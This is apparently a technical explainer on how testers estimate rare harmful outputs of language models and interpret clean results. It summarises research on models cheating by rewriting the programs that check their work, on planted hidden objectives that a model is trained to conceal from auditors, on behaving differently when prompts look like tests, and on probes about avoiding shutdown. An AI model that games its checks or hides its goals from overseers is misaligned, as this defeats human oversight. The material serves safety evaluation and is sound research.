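In the running example, exact conditioning on 9 makes every answer that scores 9 a thousand times as likely, so each has a weight of 0.001. Every sample is harmful, so the average weight is 0.001, which is the base rate. With tilted sampling at β = 1, about 76.6% of samples score 9, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.766 ≈ 0.0013. The others count as zero, so the average is again 0.001. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true rate takes about 31 tilted samples, compared with about 100,000 ordinary ones.

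The calculation for exact conditioning is circular, because nobody can know that the weight is 0.001 without already knowing the base rate. A model trained on scores avoids this problem, since the tester can calculate each answer's weight by dividing the target's probability for it by the trained model's. The trained model doesn't have to match the exact conditional distribution. If the match is poor, the estimate is noisier but still correct on average.

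### What can go wrong with the weights

The tester needs both probabilities for every sampled output, and a chat window doesn't show either. The base probability also has to reflect the sampling settings of ordinary use. If a service uses nucleus sampling, weights computed from the full distribution would count some answers that its users can never get.

Weights can also vary so much that the average is useless at any practical sample size. Suppose the target produces insults with a probability of 0.0001 and bad advice with a probability of 0.0009, for a total failure rate of 0.001. A conditioned model writes insults 99.9% of the time and bad advice 0.1% of the time. Each insult then has a weight of about 0.0001 and each piece of bad advice a weight of 0.9. A test of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only insults, which gives an estimate of 0.0001, ten times too low. If one piece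 of bad advice appears, the estimate jumps to about 0.009, nine times the true rate. The estimates from many such tests average out to the true rate, but almost no single test comes close to it.

Long answers make this worse, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, weights typically differ from the median by a factor of about 7 after 100 tokens and about 55 after 400.

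The most serious problem is a failure that q never produces. If the conditioned model wrote only insults, every sample would have the same weight and the estimate would settle at 0.0001, but nothing in the samples would show that it had missed nine-tenths of the risk. LogitTilt, the token-mixing method in BLOOM-WILT, can miss failures this way because its probability floor removes the target's rarest tokens.

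A high estimate is better evidence that a model is dangerous than a low estimate is that it is safe. The estimate is never negative and on average is no higher than the true rate, so at most 10% of tests can overestimate that rate by a factor of ten or more. There is no similar limit on how many can underestimate it by that much.

### Estimates for five language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to five safety-trained models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4). The researchers used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreak wording. They counted an answer as harmful if the benchmark's judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1.

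They first sampled each model 10,000 times per request, and compared this with a single answer built by always taking the most probable token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

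The last column is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The researchers acknowledge that judges make mistakes but don't estimate how many of these first failures are real.

To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each target by steering. They compared the model's average internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, took the difference as a "refusal direction", and partly removed that direction from the activations while the model wrote. Unlike reward-conditioned generation, this method changes the model's activations and doesn't request a score or label.

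Two adjustments keep the weights from becoming extreme. At each token, the program can mix the unsafe version's predictions with the target's, so any answer the target could give remains possible. It can also switch to the unmodified target after a set number of tokens. From then on p and q are identical, so later tokens don't affect the weight.

The best possible q for this purpose is exact conditioning on harm, with q proportional to p × h. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the combination of steering strength, mixing and hand-over point that came closest to it. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but moved the model further from the target, which made the estimates noisier. The setting with the highest elicited failure rate therefore may not be the best one for estimating the base rate.

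With 1,000 samples per request from the unsafe version, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The reported saving in samples is 10- to 20-fold. This is far below the 3,000-fold saving in the three-score example, probably because a steered model only roughly reproduces the target's own failures.

The comparison covers only fairly common failures because it excludes requests for which ordinary sampling found none. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are much smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. Nobody has checked that estimate, and doing so by ordinary sampling would take hundreds of billions of answers.

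The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for two failures that don't need a harmful request, flattering agreement and invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the failure was rare. These tests are closer to everyday use, but each had only 20 questions, all leading and likely to cause the failure. The researchers say a typical safe prompt would have a negligible chance of causing either failure.

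### How much the wording matters

Each of these estimates is for one exact prompt, and small changes to the wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The researchers found this by asking Grok-3, a model from xAI, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. The table shows the results for one randomly chosen request, about spreading xenophobia.

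| Model | Harm probability, original wording | Harm probability, worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The last column shows the worst rewording, so a typical one would have a much smaller effect. Some rewordings shifted the emphasis slightly, although the researchers judged them generally equivalent. A check with ordinary sampling supports the finding. The researchers drew 100 answers for each of 100 requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%.

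The deployment failure rate weights each prompt by how often users send it:

deployment failure rate = Σₓ P(x) × P(failure | x)

Suppose users choose equally among 26 wordings of the xenophobia request, and Phi-4 fails 19% of the time on one of them and once in a million on the others. Its average failure rate is then 0.7%. A tester who measured the failure rate on the original wording perfectly would still underestimate that average by a factor of about 8,000.

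### Estimating the probability of a rare input

Importance sampling also works on inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a random input makes a model choose one particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable token, so only the input was random. One method drew inputs from a distribution q that favoured inputs for which the model gave the target token a high score, then weighted each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original input distribution.

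The events had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion samples and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best overall, but its estimate will probably be zero if it finds no input that triggers the failure.

They therefore also tried a method that can work without such an input. It splits the activations from each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 runs then yield about 4 billion artificial activations, some of which may trigger the failure even if no real run did. The method's weakness is that the two parts may not be independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found in later tests that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

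Overestimating isn't always a disadvantage. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of a true probability P by

loss = P/e − log(P/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. The later study used different losses to compare the older method with its own, which advances through intermediate levels in activation space. The new method usually did better when the loss penalized errors in both directions about equally, but the older one could do better when the loss penalized underestimates much more. The best estimator therefore depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm would do more damage.

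Both studies used input distributions defined by a formula, mostly strings of independently chosen tokens. No such formula is available for real users' queries, but testers can collect a sample of real or realistic queries and estimate the failure probability for each. The sample may still not contain the most dangerous queries.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the most dangerous query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour. They sample the model normally, so this is not an elicited failure rate, despite the name.

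They convert each elicitation probability P to a score:

ψ = −log(−log P)

This stretches out both ends of the scale. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in a thousand −1.9, one in two 0.4 and nine in ten 2.3. The forecast assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

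Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n should then exceed the score

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

and its elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−ψₙ)). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some support for the straight line. The maxima of many distributions tend towards one of three standard forms, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this kind. That a model's scores follow this form rather than another is an assumption.

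Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has a probability of 0.1% on the line and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of 1%. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log P by two-thirds. The forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000, although no query in the test exceeded about 1%.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used queries seeking instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence per substance, which misses every other way of giving the same information. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked it against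 a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000.

Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average error and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

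A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real failures. Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because these probabilities were much higher and left less room for error. When no test query failed more than half the time but a later query did, the forecast had predicted that later failure rate would exceed half in 75% of cases.

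Another experiment used multiple-choice questions instead of attacks. It asked about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model elsewhere, using 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But the questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do when responding freely.

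The highest probability is also not the only risk. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. Forecasts of that chance from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger set of queries from the same source as the test, and at most a thousand times its size. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they didn't test that scale or a change in the kind of query. Such a change is likely in practice because attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model.

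### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

A forecast can fail badly if the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query, because the forecast is then based only on the other queries. If one query in 1,000 is of that kind, a test of 250 queries has a 78% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 2,050 queries has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found this kind of error with real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They trace forecast errors to three sources. Random variation in the highest test scores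 usually makes forecasts too high, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. A curved tail can make them too high or too low, and a kind of query missing from the test makes them too low.

No forecaster can correct the last error if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. At each training step, they split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, forecast the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce

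loss = Σⱼ wⱼ × (forecast score − actual score)²

where j runs over the deployment scores that lie beyond the range of the test set, and wⱼ sets how much each one counts.

A model could also reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any part of the update that would raise a query's risk score. An alternative, *minimal-change training*, penalises scores only when they rise above their original values, so scores that have fallen can return to where they started. It also discourages the model from bunching the highest scores together, which would reduce the error without straightening the tail.

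The paper illustrates minimal-change training with Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and one set of toxic prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this set because its original forecast error was large. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low before training and within 0.3 afterwards. Over 200 random splits of the same prompts, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 1.5 to 0.64 orders of magnitude. Across all 40 sets kept out of training, forecasts improved for 33, and the median squared error reduction was 3.3-fold, equivalent to making the error itself about 1.8 times smaller.

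The main method helped much more in an artificial game where users try to extract a password from the model. It cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than 6 for training the model directly to keep the password secret. But Schwarzer and Niekum designed the game so that the original forecast would usually fail. In a second artificial task, where an agent avoids traps on a grid, the main method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance did about as well.

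The main limitation for a red-team tester is that the forecast improves only for the retrained model, not the original, so a developer would do this retraining before release. Although minimal-change training lowers risk on average, it made at least one prompt riskier in each of the 40 toxic-prompt sets, in the worst case by a factor of about ten.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The score in the password game covers only the first token, so a model could improve it by revealing the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies each from the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none. In an early attempt on the toxic prompts, the training destroyed the models' ability to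 write normal replies.

### Comparing two models

Elicited failure rates can show which of two models fails more easily under a particular method, but only if the method is applied to both with equal strength. When the judge's output is only yes or no, exact tilted sampling multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a known factor, e^β. The table shows the effect on the two models from the start of the section.

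| Factor applied to the odds of harm | Fails once in 1,000 | Fails once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary sampling) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The models look very different at a factor of 1,000 but the same at a billion, so testers should compare models at several strengths and put little weight on rates near 0% or 100%. If the factor is known, they can also calculate the base rate from the elicited rate. With a factor of 1,000, for example, an elicited rate of 50% implies a base rate of about 0.1%. Steering vectors, behaviour prompts and trained labels have no known factor, and the same setting may affect two models very differently. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength for each model so that both move equally far from their own base distributions, as measured by the KL divergence.

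Changing the number of samples per prompt can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails once in 1,000 tries on every prompt. With one sample per prompt, A fails on 2% of prompts and B on 0.1%. With 10,000 samples per prompt, A still fails on 2%, but B fails at least once on nearly all of them. If users send all the prompts equally often, A is still twenty times as likely to fail in use. A similar reversal occurred in the study that sampled five models 10,000 times, where Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but on more of them after 1,000 samples each.

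A comparison of two models should use the same prompts for both, with several wordings of each request, because rewording a request can change the result a thousandfold. Prompts optimised against one model make the comparison unfair, since they usually work less well on the other. The judge and its threshold should also be the same, but the comparison can still be unfair if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer, so people should check a sample of flagged outputs from each model separately.

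Comparing how often two models fail in ordinary use requires estimating each model's base rate of failure on the same sample of realistic queries. Each model should run with the sampling settings its own users get, even if they differ between models, because those settings affect how safe it is. The difference between the estimates also has to be larger than the method's error. In the main experiment of Jones and colleagues, forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. With errors that large, a tenfold gap between two models is only weak evidence that one is safer.

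## What does it show if conditioning finds no failure?

If conditioning finds no failure, the test has shown only that failures are uncommon among the outputs it sampled. Harmless outputs can't prove that a model never fails, however many there are, although a single harmful output confirmed by a person is enough to prove that the model that wrote it can fail. A test that finds no failures does put an easily calculated upper limit on the failure rate.

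### The rule of three

Suppose each output has a probability r of being harmful. The chance that n independent outputs are all harmless is then (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the shortcut 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests with n samples would find no failure, so testers call 3/n an upper limit with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut to surgeons for samples larger than 30. With 10 clean samples, the exact limit is 26% and the shortcut gives 30%. With 300, both give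 about 1%.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. In the running example, 300 harmless answers to the prompt would put its failure rate below 1%, but this limit doesn't cover other prompts. It also doesn't show how bad a failure can be. The true failure rate is 0.1%, and the worst answer still scores 9.

Failure-free samples from a conditioned model put an upper limit on its failure rate under conditioning, but they limit its ordinary failure rate only if the tester knows how strong the conditioning is. If exact tilted sampling multiplies the odds of harm by 1,000, for example, 300 harmless outputs put the ordinary rate below about one in 100,000, a limit that would otherwise take 300,000 ordinary samples to establish. The strength of a trained label or a steering vector is unknown, so 300 harmless outputs produced with one may be no better evidence than 300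 ordinary outputs.

The samples must also be independent. If a tester collects a hundred answers to each of eight questions, the 800 answers cover only eight questions. Even if the tester drew those questions at random from real traffic and none of them ever caused a failure, up to 31% of users' questions could still cause one.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it eight standard questions unrelated to fish, sampled 100 answers to each and found no misaligned ones. By the rule of three, 800 clean answers put the average rate on those questions below 0.4%. One question came from a user who was bored on a road trip. When they changed this to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The 0.4% limit was correct for the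 original questions but did not apply to the changed one.

### Other reasons for a clean result

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number studied. A tester using conditioned sampling also has to rule out several faults in the method itself.

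If conditioning finds no failure, the model may have ignored the conditioning value. Ignoring the label for a rare failure barely raises the training loss, so this is most likely for the failures that testers most want to find. A simple check is to request low, middle and high scores on the same prompts and compare the judge's average ratings. But a model that responds well to requests for rudeness may still ignore requests for something rarer, so the check should include a known failure about as rare as the ones the tester is looking for.

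The scored data may also contain no examples of the failure, in which case the model has to extrapolate to produce one on request. Finding no failure then adds little to what the first batch of samples showed. If none of 100,000 ordinary samples scored 10, the rule of three puts the rate of 10s on those prompts below 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Conditioned samples without a 10 hardly lower that limit, because nobody knows whether the model could have produced a 10 on request.

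The judge may miss some failures. If it detects a share d of them, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3/(n × d). The HarmBench classifier found 56% of the harmful responses in Wan and colleagues' comparison, so at that detection rate, 300 clean outputs give a limit of about 1.8% instead of 1%. This correction assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, clean outputs can't show how rare that kind is, however many are sampled.

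Overall agreement with human reviewers can hide this problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide whether programs had cheated on coding tests, and compared its labels with human ones. On one model's LeetCode solutions, the two agreed 96% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.60. The likely reason is that cheating was rare in that set, so a judge that never flagged anything would also have agreed with people most of the time. Testers can measure d directly by mixing known harmful answers into the outputs the judge grades.

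The target may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares this to King Lear, who asked his daughters how much they loved him and divided his kingdom between the two who flattered him. Conditioning doesn't avoid this problem, because if the tester collected the training answers with prompts that looked like tests, the target may have answered them all harmlessly, leaving the conditioned copy no failures to learn from. Prompts taken from real conversations are less likely to look like tests, but they may still lack the cue that triggers a failure, as the road-trip question did.

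### Does the trained copy represent the deployed model?

A copy trained to misbehave on request can fail in ways the deployed model never would, because training can add behaviour as well as reveal it. *Countdown-Code* shows that adding behaviour can take very little data. Khalifa and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by editing either the puzzle or the program.

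Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat when it was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the check. In a second experiment, the model was first trained on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After the same reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96.3% of the puzzles when it always chose its most probable token. When the cheating examples were removed before the first stage, cheating stayed near zero throughout. The behaviour therefore came from o4-mini's mistakes, and reinforcement learning amplified it.

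The training data may also have determined how the model cheated. This model nearly always rewrote the checking program. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and it always changed the puzzle's target number. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training examples caused the difference. But it gives a tester good reason not to assume that the target is prone to the same kind of failure as the copy.

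Another experiment in *Countdown-Code* is closer to conditioning, although it used an instruction instead of a score. During reinforcement learning, each prompt included a note that described the loophole and how to use it. With the note, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed it for testing, cheating almost disappeared. They concluded that the behaviour was "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". Testing the models only without the note would therefore have given no hint of how often they cheated with it.

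That conclusion may be too reassuring, because the researchers report results only with the note and without it. Dubiński and colleagues tried a wider range of prompts on models trained in a similar way. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt telling it that it was malicious, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. This is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the prompt, so that the model behaves well once the prompt is removed. The trained models mostly behaved well without a system prompt, but some harmless prompts, including one that told the model to be direct and honest, led to misaligned answers on topics unrelated to code. These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on versions trained on secure code, so the training had added the behaviour.

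Copies trained in the same way can also behave differently. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on data that gave them a Hitler persona, along with an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters. They excluded one model because it kept the persona even without the prompt. When given a different prompt that only asked for funny role-play, some of the remaining nine never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A tester who trained only one copy could have seen no failure or a frequent one.

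Training on the target's own answers can make the copy more representative, but doesn't always. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely, using either its own false answers or another model's. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own text, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Training on its own text also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but did not help Qwen3-32B.

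Finding no failures in a fine-tuned copy also doesn't show that the target has none, because fine-tuning can suppress failures that the target still has. Testers should therefore train several copies and test any prompts that cause failures on the unmodified target. If they can read the target's token probabilities, they can also check whether fine-tuning has made the target's known failures less likely in the copy.

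### Leakage between modes

A conditioned model learns to write harmful text when asked for it, and may also write some of it when asked for something else. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested a more surprising possibility, that a model can learn to produce text that its training only penalised.

The experiment used Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26. It had three phases:

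1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. Roger chose 2,560 passwords and trained the model to avoid them after "regular", showing it each one 60 times. He froze half of the network during this phase.
3. He trained the model to write 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while it continued to avoid all of them after "regular". The other 5%, or 128 passwords, never appeared as something to write.

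If the model had learned nothing usable about the 128 passwords, it would have given each of their tokens a probability of 1/26, or about 3.8%, after "reverse". The actual probability was 13% higher on average, about 4.3%. Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as likely as a random guess. That is still about one chance in 6 × 10²¹, so the model would practically never write one. The effect was consistent over eight runs, though Roger measured it at the point in the third phase where it was strongest. It disappeared without the two prefixes or the freezing, and it depended on the choice of model and on most of the penalised passwords being useful in the third phase.

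The result shows that penalised text can leave usable traces in a model, but the method was too artificial to show how often this happens in ordinary training. Reward-conditioned models face a more direct risk. Roger points out that their training makes bad text *more* likely after a low-reward prefix, so it wouldn't be surprising if a model that paid too little attention to the prefix also wrote such text after a high-reward one. The passwords, by contrast, leaked because the model had learned a general rule for reversing its own avoidance. In red-teaming, where a high harm score corresponds to the low-reward prefix, leakage would appear as harmful answers to requests for a harm score of zero. The magic-token model gave negative answers 0.6% of the time in positive mode, and some of these might be leakage.

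Later work gives stronger evidence that such modes aren't isolated from each other. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of bad advice, again with a system prompt describing a malicious assistant. Without a system prompt, an average of 1.2% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 48.1% under the training prompt. Less direct prompts, such as one about risky advice, also raised the rate.

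They then tried to predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activations just before it began to answer and compared them with the average during training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, where 1 would mean that it ordered the prompts perfectly. Similarity of wording and meaning, measured by a separate text model, predicted the rate less well, with a correlation of 0.67. In a second experiment, where the hidden behaviour was writing in capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These results are correlations from one family of models, but a tester could use the activation measure to choose which prompts to try first. It requires knowing the training context, which testers know for a copy they trained themselves.

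Further training on harmless data can make misaligned behaviour harder to detect without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time when prompted to format its answers as code. Even with the right prompt, a test of 100 answers would miss a failure that rare about two-thirds of the time.

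### Calibration with planted behaviours

Testers can measure how often a method misses failures by trying it on a model with a known fault. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers invented 52 biases for the reward models used in training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They taught Claude that reward models had these biases, then trained it to exploit some of them and never admit why. The model also exploited biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

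Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, mainly by locating the documents that had taught the model about the biases. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real fault may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

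In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it publicly. Before they trained it to conceal its objective, an automated questioner could get it to confess. Afterwards, confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner knew the objective or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

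Two indirect methods that had worked on Anthropic's model also failed in the replication. Having the model write the user's next message had revealed the biases in 1.2% of Anthropic's samples, and having it describe the assistant in the third person had revealed them in 11.4%. The replication ran each method 100 times. At a 1.2% success rate, all 100 runs would fail about 30% of the time, so the first method may work equally well on both models. At an 11.4% rate, all 100 would almost never fail, so the models do differ in how they respond to the second method.

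The model still exploited the biases as often as before, but it hid the reason. A judge looking for harm would probably give an unnecessary film recommendation a score of zero. The researchers found one lead inside the model, a feature that was active when it exploited a bias. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't already know the answer.

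A larger set of planted faults shows how much the detection rate depends on how the faults are planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which made 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the training method that made detection easiest and 22.2% with the one that made it hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same.

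A detection rate tells a tester how much a clean result should lower the suspicion of a fault. If f is the chance of a fault before the test and d is the detection rate, then after a clean result

chance of a fault = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + 1 − f]

If the chance that the model has the failure starts at 20%, a clean result lowers it to 11% when d, the chance that the test detects a failure that is present, is 51.3%, but only to 16% when d is 22.2%. Repeating the test helps less than this calculation suggests if every run has the same blind spot. Changing the method helped far more in one group of *AuditBench* models, where the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation, but in 15 of 16 with each of two other tools.

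The rates for natural faults may be higher or lower than these. Planted faults come from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves traces that a fault acquired gradually might not. When Anthropic's model generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of samples mentioned the biases, which the researchers attribute to how they had trained it. But they also trained it not to reveal the biases, and many natural faults aren't hidden in this way. A method that misses planted faults will probably also miss similar natural ones, but finding planted faults doesn't show that it would find other kinds.

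None of these audits conditioned generation on a harm score, so the detection rate of reward-conditioned generation is unknown. To measure it, one group could plant failures of known frequency in copies of the target, and a second group could run the whole procedure on them, from sampling to judging, without knowing what to look for. Even if the second group found all of 20 planted failures, the miss rate for failures of that kind could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound).
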